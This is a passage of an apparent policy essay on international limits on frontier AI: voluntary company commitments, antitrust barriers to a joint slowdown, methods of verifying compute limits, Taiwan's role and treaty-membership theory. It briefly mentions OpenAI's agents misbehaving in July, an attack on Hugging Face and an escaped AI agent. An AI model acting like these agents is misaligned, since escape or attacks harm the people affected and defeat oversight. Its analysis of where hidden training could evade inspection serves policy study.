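|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | December 2024 | First signatories published August 2025 |
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 17 | 26, plus xAI for one chapter |
| Chinese signatories | Zhipu, later MiniMax and 01.AI | All, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | None on the first list |
| Leading developers missing | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | All the American ones | Meta and all the Chinese ones |

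Zhipu is the only one of the 11 developers at or near the frontier to have signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones. Its example shows that a Chinese open-weight developer will sometimes sign a text that American companies have also signed, but also that signing can have little effect. Zhipu was not among the 12 companies that METR counted as having published a frontier safety policy by December 2025. No government had promised to enforce the Seoul commitments, and Zhipu went on to publish GLM-5.3.

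The Chinese commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about their practices. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, but they did not promise to halt a model whose risks they could not control. A joint text based on what the two lists share would be easy to write, but it would omit the promise to halt such a model, which is the most important one.

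The EU code of practice is different because a law, the AI Act, backs it. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to obey the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign can show more easily that they comply with the Act, but they do not get a legal presumption of compliance. Only formal European standards can give that, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The code offers nothing to a company without customers in Europe, such as a Chinese developer that has excluded the EU from its licence.

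### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Companies can usually promise to test their models without legal trouble, but they face much more legal risk if they promise one another to slow down. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight explain that courts apply this rule in two ways. If competitors work together on something legitimate, a court weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. If they simply agree to produce less, the agreement is illegal whatever its effects, and a court will probably not consider their reasons.

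A pact among AI companies to delay stronger models could easily look like an agreement to limit competition, and good intentions have not saved such agreements before. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that the ban protected the public from cheap and dangerous structures. An AI company that told a judge it had delayed its next model to prevent a catastrophe would be making a similar argument about a larger danger, with less engineering experience to support it.

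The wording of an agreement between companies strongly affects its antitrust risk. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, and an American law on cooperative research gives it some protection, but it leaves out the limit on speed, which was the purpose of Amodei's proposal. He suggested that companies might jointly limit training compute, how they run training, and the use of AI to improve AI. Each of these limits would raise its own antitrust questions, while letting outside evaluators into a laboratory raises none because a company can do it alone.

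A pact that included European or Chinese developers would have to satisfy their laws as well. The EU's founding treaties forbid agreements between companies that limit "technical development", with exceptions for agreements that benefit consumers. China's anti-monopoly law bans competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology. In the United States, a president's promise not to prosecute would not be enough, because private parties can sue for three times their losses. Congress would probably have to pass an exemption.

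Governments can avoid most of the problem by setting the limit themselves. If the United States and China agreed on a ceiling and each made it law, OpenAI and Moonshot could follow their own governments' laws without needing an agreement with each other. American companies can also lawfully lobby Congress together for such a ceiling. Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down on the day he published it, so their three companies, all leading American developers, could start by asking Congress for a law that binds them all.

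## Whether rivals can verify compliance, and whose help they need

If the United States and China both wrote a ceiling into law, each would want proof that the other was enforcing it. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks China's compliance would be impossible to check. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News in September 2026, contrasting AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports the remark and also quotes a social media account linked to Chinese state media that wanted the United States to show first that safety rules work on its own companies. But in May, Sacks thought limited talks with Beijing were worth exploring, for example on cyber standards, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

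People who think verification is possible usually start with the hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually check large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways, three based on technology and three on people. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

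### Counting the chips

Under a chip registry, the manufacturer would give each AI chip an identity number at the factory, and the chip's owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips to confirm that they were where the registry listed them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would work for new chips, because so few companies make them that the parties could, in the worst case, halt production.

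A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds can't have come from more than 300 kilometres away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari judges that both the registry and the location checks need engineering work but no fundamental research.

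Counting chips shows who owns them and where they are, but nothing about the models. In a war, an enemy could also use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If one developer had all of these missing chips and each was as fast as an H100, the chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days. Nobody can be sure who has them, though they are much more likely to be scattered among many owners.

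Some restricted chips may be in China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, complains that Washington has done too little to stop smugglers from taking them there. A Chinese company that declared such chips would give the United States evidence of the smuggling, so an honest count would probably require an amnesty.

### Finding and inspecting data centres

Under most plans, each party would declare its large data centres and let inspectors in. The inspectors would compare the chips, power supply and cooling with the declaration, look for hidden rooms and leave tamper-evident cameras. They would learn the site's layout but would not need to see any model. Ansari rates inspections as usable now, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue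 that this kind of access can often replace technology that isn't ready.

Inspectors also need to know about undeclared sites. Satellites can find large ones by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten describe recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that size. The table combines their description of each size of site with a calculation of how long its chips, running at half their peak speed, would take to reach three compute thresholds.

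| H100 chips | Electricity | Cooling visible from outside | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 2 days | 3 weeks | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 3 weeks | 8 months | 6 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months | 6 years | 63 years |

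A stricter limit is harder to verify because a smaller hidden site can break it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations. A satellite would probably miss a hidden site with 1,000 chips, which could break that limit within three weeks but would need six years to reach 10²⁶.

Concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. They also admit that their figure for what satellites can detect rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

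### Checking what the chips do

It is much easier to verify that a known data centre is switched off than that a running one is not being used for forbidden training.

In one method, the developer declares the code and data behind each large training run and saves copies of the model along the way. The verifier picks random stretches of the run, repeats them from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the results roughly match. Suppose the developer has faked 1 per cent of the stretches, and that repeating a faked stretch always exposes it. The chance that 300 checks find at least one is:

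1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

In practice a developer might design data that makes a faked stretch look genuine, so the verifier would need further tests.

These checks can confirm that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. The verifier would therefore use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the site had done, and compare the total with the declared work. A site with 10,000 H100s performs about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations a month. If the estimate could be wrong by 10 per cent, the developer could hide 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations every month, which is more than the draft treaty allows for a single run.

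Verification technology is at an early stage. Software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on measurements from one Nvidia chip, whereas a frontier developer uses many thousands. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data passing in and out of a cluster, but the device is still a schematic design.

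Chips could also keep signed records of the computations they run. China would have to trust security features designed by American companies, and individual researchers on small budgets have broken such features before. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that suitable chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use.

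All these checks involve a company's most valuable secrets, including its model weights and training methods. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal system would prove compliance while keeping both sides' secrets safe. One proposal is a small computing centre that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the developer's side would control the room around them, search people as they left, and let out only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues list building such centres as work still to be done.

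### Evaluators, whistleblowers and spies

An evaluator working inside a company can see research plans and unreleased models that a power meter can't detect. For example, seeing Anthropic's internal data led METR to doubt parts of the company's public risk report. Placing evaluators inside companies requires no new technology. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, to place its own staff inside American developers.

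But an embedded evaluator can see almost everything a spy would want, so the arrangement suits a company and an evaluator it trusts. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's officials work inside its leading laboratories. Each would have to rely on evaluators the other had approved. IFP describes a possible workaround in which a trusted AI system would read the secret material, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both governments would have to trust the AI, and that trust may take time to build after the way OpenAI's agents behaved in July.

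Employees can also report violations or give them away in interviews. A large project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Whistleblower programmes are cheap and could start soon, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work against a government that used a small, carefully vetted team. Talking to foreign inspectors would also probably be riskier for a Chinese engineer than for an American one. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing.

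Intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other side's permission by intercepting messages, recruiting insiders and following shipments of chips. They have long experience of checking arms agreements. IFP wants American agencies to form a joint unit on Chinese technology. Outsiders can't judge how much such a unit would find, and an agency might have to hide its evidence to protect a source. An agency could also use an operation that checks a laboratory for violations to steal the laboratory's models.

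### The states that make and host the chips

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the frontier developers, but the two countries couldn't count the chips by themselves. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors in Taiwan and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make that memory. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Japanese companies supply many of the other machines and chemicals the factories need.

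Without these states' help, the two leading powers would have to rely largely on each other's word about how many chips they had bought. This gives states with no frontier developer a strong claim to membership. They still couldn't supply a full count, because Chinese factories make Huawei's AI chips, so American inspectors would need access to those factories too.

Verification also needs the help of other states that host data centres. IFP reports that the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. If so, an inspector could have visited every data centre in the United States and China without finding that training run. Baker and colleagues suggest making host governments responsible for reporting violations on their territory, so that a government that stayed silent would itself come under suspicion. Thailand would have to accept that duty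 itself, because a treaty between the United States and China can't impose it.

### Taiwan's place in an agreement

Taiwan is the hardest of these places to include. China claims it as its territory and won't join a treaty that treats it as a state. Yet inspectors would need access to TSMC's factories or at least its records. Taiwan would have good reason to refuse if Beijing claimed to speak for it, or if Chinese inspectors might learn how TSMC makes its chips.

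APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum whose summit Trump attended in Shenzhen in November, avoids the problem by calling its members "economies". China, Hong Kong and Taiwan all joined in 1991, with Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan's president sends an envoy to the leaders' meetings instead of attending. Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, has been the envoy several times.

APEC's wording would be easy to copy, but APEC requires much less of its members than an AI agreement would. It works by consensus, its commitments are voluntary, and it has no inspectors. The World Trade Organization is a better precedent for binding rules. It admits separate customs territories as well as states, and Taiwan joined on that basis in 2002, a few weeks after China.

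The closest precedent for inspections is the IAEA's work in Taiwan. The agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a member, under arrangements from 1971 that also involve the United States. An AI agreement could similarly leave Taiwan off the list of parties and cover its chip factories through a separate arrangement. This seems more practical than full membership, because China would not have to accept Taiwan as an equal. But China would rely on that arrangement to count American chips, so it would want inspectors who answered to neither Washington nor Taipei. Taiwan would probably want something in return.

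### Building the tools before a deal

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026), including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks for preparation, not for a slowdown now.

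IFP took up the letter's request in detail. It found that, even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. It recommends that CAISI and the industry jointly lead a consortium to make prototypes, share test hardware and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. In one proposed contest, teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams cheating. IFP also wants the United States to use its new dialogue with China to discuss which tools each side would accept, and it wants national AI institutes to work on verification methods with their Chinese counterparts.

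Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear explosions, is a good precedent for starting early. The Pentagon's research agency began it in 1959, four years before the treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But IFP also recommends tighter export controls and would use location checks on chips to catch smugglers. China could reasonably suspect that a registry was meant to contain it, unless the registry gave Beijing the same information about American chips.

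For now, Sacks is largely right that narrowly defined promises can't be verified with confidence. The United States couldn't be confident, for example, that China was limiting the use of AI to improve AI. But his claim is too broad, because inspectors could already check whether large, known data centres had shut down. The promises that governments can verify most easily are also the most drastic. IFP warns that without better verification tools, "pacing" could come to mean a pause.

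### Where cheating would be easiest

A government that wanted to cheat would probably find the weakest checks in research on algorithms. The first tests of a new training method may need only a few chips. Research done by AI agents needs more, but their power use may look much the same whether they are designing a new model or writing software for customers. To tell the difference, a verifier might have to read what the agents wrote, which would include the company's best ideas.

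Small training runs are also hard to detect, and they will matter more each year. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need six years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If training efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, by mid-2029 the same site could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today in about three weeks. Developers can also divide a run among several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but a ban on large clusters would not have prevented their training.

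Better methods also make chips missed in the first count more useful, even if no new ones go missing. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can keep any fixed level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They see it as a way to watch the most advanced models closely, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build equally capable models.

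## Whether wide membership weakens rules, and how outsiders can be brought in

The United States and China would need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Thailand and other places that make or host chips to verify compliance with a limit on AI. Each could ask for something in return, and the easiest concession to offer a reluctant state is often a weaker rule. Many scholars of international relations therefore expect a trade-off between an agreement's breadth (how many states join) and its depth (how much it changes their behavior). If they are right, an AI agreement open to every state would probably be weak, and a strict one would have to start with a few committed members, as Amodei proposes for democracies.

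### The case for starting small, and a reply

In 1998, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known case for starting an agreement with few members. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) sets out their model with eleven states that could, for example, be polluting the same sea. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution and state 11 the loosest. Members vote on a single limit that applies to them all. If all eleven states join, the majority settles on the limit that state 6 prefers. If only the first five join, they settle on state 3's, which is much stricter. Downs and his colleagues concluded that committed states should begin alone and admit others as they become willing to accept the rule.

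A stricter rule doesn't always achieve more, though. Suppose there are eleven states, and that without a treaty state 1 would emit 1 tonne, state 2 would emit 2 tonnes, and so on, for a total of 66. A club of the first five with a limit of 3 tonnes each would bring the total down to 63. A treaty of all eleven with a limit of 6 tonnes each would bring it down to 51, cutting five times as much pollution. But states that lose a vote can refuse to sign. If states 7 to 11 refused, the looser treaty would cut nothing, because the first six already emit no more than 6 tonnes each.

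Gilligan's main objection is that treaties often set different limits for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did. If state 11 insists on polluting more than the others, the others can allow this, provided it pollutes less than before. They have no reason to loosen their own limits, since state 11 gains nothing from that.

He tests this with a model in which one state proposes a limit for each of the others, and they accept or keep bargaining. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five lowers the total to about 2.2, although the fifth state still emits 1.34. If the four leave the fifth out, the total is about 3.5. Part of the difference comes from the four, who together emit about 1.5 units in the smaller treaty and 0.8 in the larger one. They are willing to cut more when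 they get something from the fifth state in return.

However, the fifth state would be slightly better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making any. It joins in Gilligan's model only because he assumes that no treaty starts until every invited state accepts. He acknowledges this limitation, which is a large one for AI because a state can wait while others restrain themselves.

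The trade-off between wide membership and strict rules also depends on whether the rules can differ from state to state. Deadlines, reporting duties and the number of large training runs could differ, but a ban on superintelligence could not, since any exempted state would be free to build it. Tests for dangerous models are also of little use unless all members use the same ones. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off can appear when members need a single policy, as European countries did when they created a shared currency. The strictest AI proposals need a single policy too, so his argument against the trade-off applies least to them.

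### What the treaty record shows

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked for the trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each text contained certain features and how many states had ratified it by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. They allowed for how long each had been open for ratification.

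| Feature of the treaty | Ratifications compared with treaties without it |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Aid open to all members | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more |

Precise targets deterred states from joining, as the trade-off predicts, but monitoring and enforcement did not. The figure of 648 per cent for aid probably exaggerates what aid can do, because negotiators are most likely to offer it in treaties that they already want rich and poor countries to join. Some of those countries might have joined without it.

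The finding on enforcement also needs care, because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement clause. They admit that many of these clauses may have almost no force, and weak clauses give states little reason to stay out. Their sample also excludes every treaty that failed during negotiation, which is where demands for real inspections would do the most damage. The United States and China might both ratify an AI treaty with a weak monitoring clause but refuse one that let inspectors into their laboratories.

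Trade agreements provide some evidence on the other side. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, by Bearce and Eldredge, estimates how much membership in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade. It uses gravity models, which typically predict the trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Both bodies raised trade most when they had the fewest members, and the working-paper version reports that the effect became statistically insignificant as more countries joined.

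This fits the trade-off, but it could have causes other than weaker rules. The early members may have been the countries with the most to gain from trading with one another. Later members may also have joined after the biggest tariff cuts. Gilligan points out that GATT's founders didn't keep anyone out for being too protectionist, and India, one of the world's most protectionist countries, was an early member.

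The record supports a narrower claim than the one Downs and his colleagues made. Precise obligations do seem to keep some states from joining a treaty, and aid can bring some of them in. But Bernauer and colleagues count every ratification equally, and some states' ratifications would matter far more than others' for an AI treaty.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023. The number of endorsements of their declarations roughly tripled while the promises on safety became vaguer, which at first sight looks like a trade-off between wide membership and strong rules.

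| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who did not | What it promised on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None of the countries attending | Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs, including China | United States, Britain | AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other aims |
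| Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Voluntary initiatives on trustworthy AI |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK Government (2023) called a world first, was not binding. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski) and gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they were to meet through testing and other measures.

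On the second day, a smaller group went further and backed work between governments and developers on testing new models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies or laboratories in this group, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not among them. This is the best evidence for the trade-off in the series because it compares a wide group with a narrow one at the same event. But the narrow group may have agreed more easily because its members were friendly with each other, not because there were fewer of them.

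In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on identifying the level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer took precautions. China took part in the summit but didn't sign, and gave no public reason. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a separate declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The firmest promise came from the companies that said they would halt a model in extreme cases.

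CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the United States and Britain rejected the Paris declaration for different reasons. A British spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The American government did not immediately explain its refusal, but Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit against "excessive regulation", DW reports.

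The Delhi declaration was released a day late, with endorsements from both the United States and China, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Britain and Russia also endorsed it, ThePrint (2026) reports. It had 88 endorsers at first, and Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days. In the text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the endorsers promise to respect national sovereignty and take note of a "voluntary and non-binding" framework for spreading access to AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Companies also made voluntary commitments on frontier AI, but the first concerned data on how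 people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

Four summits can't show that the extra members caused the weaker promises, because too much else changed at the same time. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France wanted investment in its AI industry, and India wanted poorer countries to share the benefits of AI. Hosts who care less about catastrophic risks will write less about them, however many countries they invite. The American government also changed between Seoul and Paris, and Trump's officials would probably have refused a strict text whether it had ten signatories or 61.

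Paris also fits the theory poorly. Britain refused to sign partly because the declaration's commitments were too weak, so a more specific text might have kept it in. None of the declarations was binding, and the promises in the four cases differed only slightly in strength, so they can't show how many states would leave a treaty with inspections. In the UN's cyber talks, a small group deadlocked and an open one reached consensus, which is another reason not to read too much into the numbers.

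### Why states stay out even when everyone would gain

The economist Scott Barrett has shown that states may stay out of an agreement even when they like its rules, because they can benefit from it without joining. The trade-off between wide membership and strong rules assumes instead that states stay out because they dislike the rules.

A simple version of his model has ten equal states. Complying with a safety rule costs a state 2.5, for example in lost sales. Each state that complies makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to every state, including itself. If *k* states comply, each of them gets *k* − 2.5 and each outsider gets *k*.

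| States that comply | Each complying state gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – |

If all ten complied, each would gain 7.5. But any one of them could get 9 by leaving while the other nine carried on. The same incentive breaks up every coalition of four or more. In a coalition of four, each member gets 1.5 but could get 3 by leaving.

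Only a coalition of three is stable. If one member leaves, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing to comply, so they stop too. The leaver then gets nothing, so each member stays. No outsider has a reason to join, since it gets 3 outside and would get 1.5 as the fourth member. A coalition of three produces a total gain of 22.5 for the ten states, compared with 75 if they all complied.

A state that leaves a larger coalition saves 2.5 and loses 1, for a net gain of 1.5. If every state believes the members would impose a penalty of more than 1.5 on each outsider, all ten have reason to stay, and the members never have to impose it.

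Reaching ten members may still be difficult if the penalty depends on how many members impose it. Suppose that each member can impose a penalty of 0.4 on an outsider. Three members can impose only 1.2, which isn't enough to attract a fourth. Four can impose 1.6, so a fifth state will join, followed by the rest. The drafters could avoid this problem by having the treaty take effect only once five states had ratified it.

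### Where AI differs from the model

States are far from equal in AI. Suppose that two of the ten account for 80 per cent of both the danger and the cost of removing it. Each of these two leaders then pays 10 to comply and makes every state safer by 4, while each of the other eight pays 0.625 and contributes 0.25. If all ten comply, the total gain is still 75, but the eight smaller states get 9.375 each and the leaders get nothing. The leaders would need either a payment to join or a penalty for staying out of more than 6, four times the earlier threshold. The smaller states would have to impose most of that penalty, though offending the two leaders would hurt them more than offending anyone else.

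This example assumes that all ten states value safety equally. The leading states might value it more, since their own companies' accidents often happen at home. But they bear nearly all the burden of any limit on frontier AI, so the number of countries that support a limit is a poor guide to whether the leading states will accept it.

Military rivalry further raises the penalty needed to keep states in the agreement. In the model, an outsider gains from other states' restraint but doesn't threaten them. If staying out also gave a state a military lead that it valued at 5, the penalty in the equal-state version would have to exceed 6.5. Its rival might also refuse to stay in the agreement while falling behind, whatever the other eight did. But two rivals also face a penalty that the model leaves out, because each can threaten to resume racing if the other does. That threat makes an agreement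 between two leaders easier to sustain than one among many small states that each hope nobody will notice their absence.

Penalties also hurt the states that impose them. If nine members each lose 0.5 by punishing the tenth, and each would gain 1 if the tenth gave in, punishment is worthwhile when they think it more likely than not to work. If the tenth state holds out, the nine lose a total of 4.5 and gain nothing. In Gilligan's model, members punish a cheat by returning to their old policies for a while, which hurts all of them. That is tolerable for pollution, but a few months of unrestricted frontier AI training could produce a model whose dangers no later agreement could undo.

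The model also assumes that each complying state adds some safety, which fits cyberattacks better than the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues. If a single developer's superintelligence could kill everyone, the world might be no safer with nine states complying than with none. A state that left would then get 0 instead of 9, so all ten would stay without any penalty, provided each trusted the others to comply. This holds only if governments share that view of the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence is harmless or far away would still be tempted to leave, so a treaty's penalties have to be large enough to deter it.

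### Four ways of making membership worthwhile

A state that stays out of an agreement still benefits from a healthier ozone layer or a lower risk of an AI disaster, but other states can keep it out of a market or an aid fund. The agreements that have attracted the most members usually tie the shared benefit to one that members can deny to outsiders.

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, used trade restrictions and aid to bring in outsiders. Gilligan reports that its first members, 29 states and the European Community, together consumed 82 per cent of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were destroying the layer. They agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-parties, so a country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers. Developing countries got an extra ten years to meet the limits and, from 1990, money from a fund that richer members paid into. China and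 India joined soon after the fund was created, and every other UN member has since joined. Bernauer and colleagues attribute much of the protocol's very wide membership to this aid.

The trade ban was unusually credible because it also protected members' own manufacturers from competitors who ignored the rules. Industry was also finding substitutes for CFCs, which made compliance affordable. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute that gives a government the same power with less danger.

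The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-parties, including some with ordinary industrial uses. American chemical companies stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, so they lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, days before it took effect. This precedent is encouraging for AI because it shows that a trade rule can influence even a great power if the companies that would lose money can lobby its government. But joining did not guarantee compliance. Syria became a party in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons again.

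The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to pursue disarmament. All the others gave up the right to build them and got help with civilian nuclear technology. Almost every state joined the treaty, which is roughly the kind Gilligan recommends, with broad membership and different obligations. It is less useful as a model for AI because countries could not easily agree on who belonged in the privileged class. A cut-off date today would suit the United States and probably China, but India would probably object, as it did to the nuclear treaty. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India although it had never joined. A state that expects a similar exception for AI has less reason to join early.

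In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would set a minimum carbon price and charge a small, uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, no coalition that made serious cuts in emissions was stable without penalties, but a modest tariff could sustain a large coalition. Nobody has built such a club. Nordhaus wanted international law changed to permit these tariffs and forbid retaliation against them, but the United States and China can be expected to retaliate against each other in a trade dispute.

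Attracting members is useful only if the treaty works, and many treaties don't. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched about 24,000 records, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, and combined the results of the 82 that reported enough detail. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what they were meant to. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect overall.

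*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, identifies enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, as the only design choice that might make the other kinds of treaty more effective. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators softened the text until everyone could accept it. This pattern supports Downs and his colleagues more directly than the AI summits do, but it is only a correlation. UN bodies handle many of the hardest subjects, so a human rights treaty might have worked just as badly if only ten states had written it.

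The review may also underestimate security treaties. Researchers can compare tariffs before and after a trade deal, but they can't observe how many countries would have nuclear weapons today without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The review's finding on transparency may not apply to AI incidents either, because a hospital warned about an escaped AI agent can disconnect its computers even if nobody punishes the developer. The case for enforcement is much stronger for a limit on training, because a state gains by breaking it. Bernauer and colleagues' results suggest that enforcement clauses need not drive members away, although nobody has tested this with clauses strong enough to restrain a great power.

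### Chips, models and markets

Advanced chips look like the best inducement for joining an AI agreement, because sellers can refuse a particular buyer. But withholding chips penalizes a state for staying out only to the extent that it would fare better inside. American export controls therefore give Beijing no reason to sign if it expects them to continue either way. To turn the controls into an inducement, Washington would have to say which chips China could buy after which verified steps.

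Selling chips to China as a reward for joining an agreement would be risky, because China could use them to catch up and then leave. The sellers could reduce the risk by releasing chips in stages, or by renting computing power in monitored data centres instead of shipping hardware. China might find rented chips a poor reward, since the owner could switch them off in a crisis.

Offering chips would work better with countries that host data centres. Thailand or the United Arab Emirates could get reliable supplies in return for reporting large training runs and admitting inspectors. They would have few other obligations, and their help would close off one of the easier ways to hide a training run. The Montreal Protocol's mix of aid and trade limits also seems best suited to states like these.

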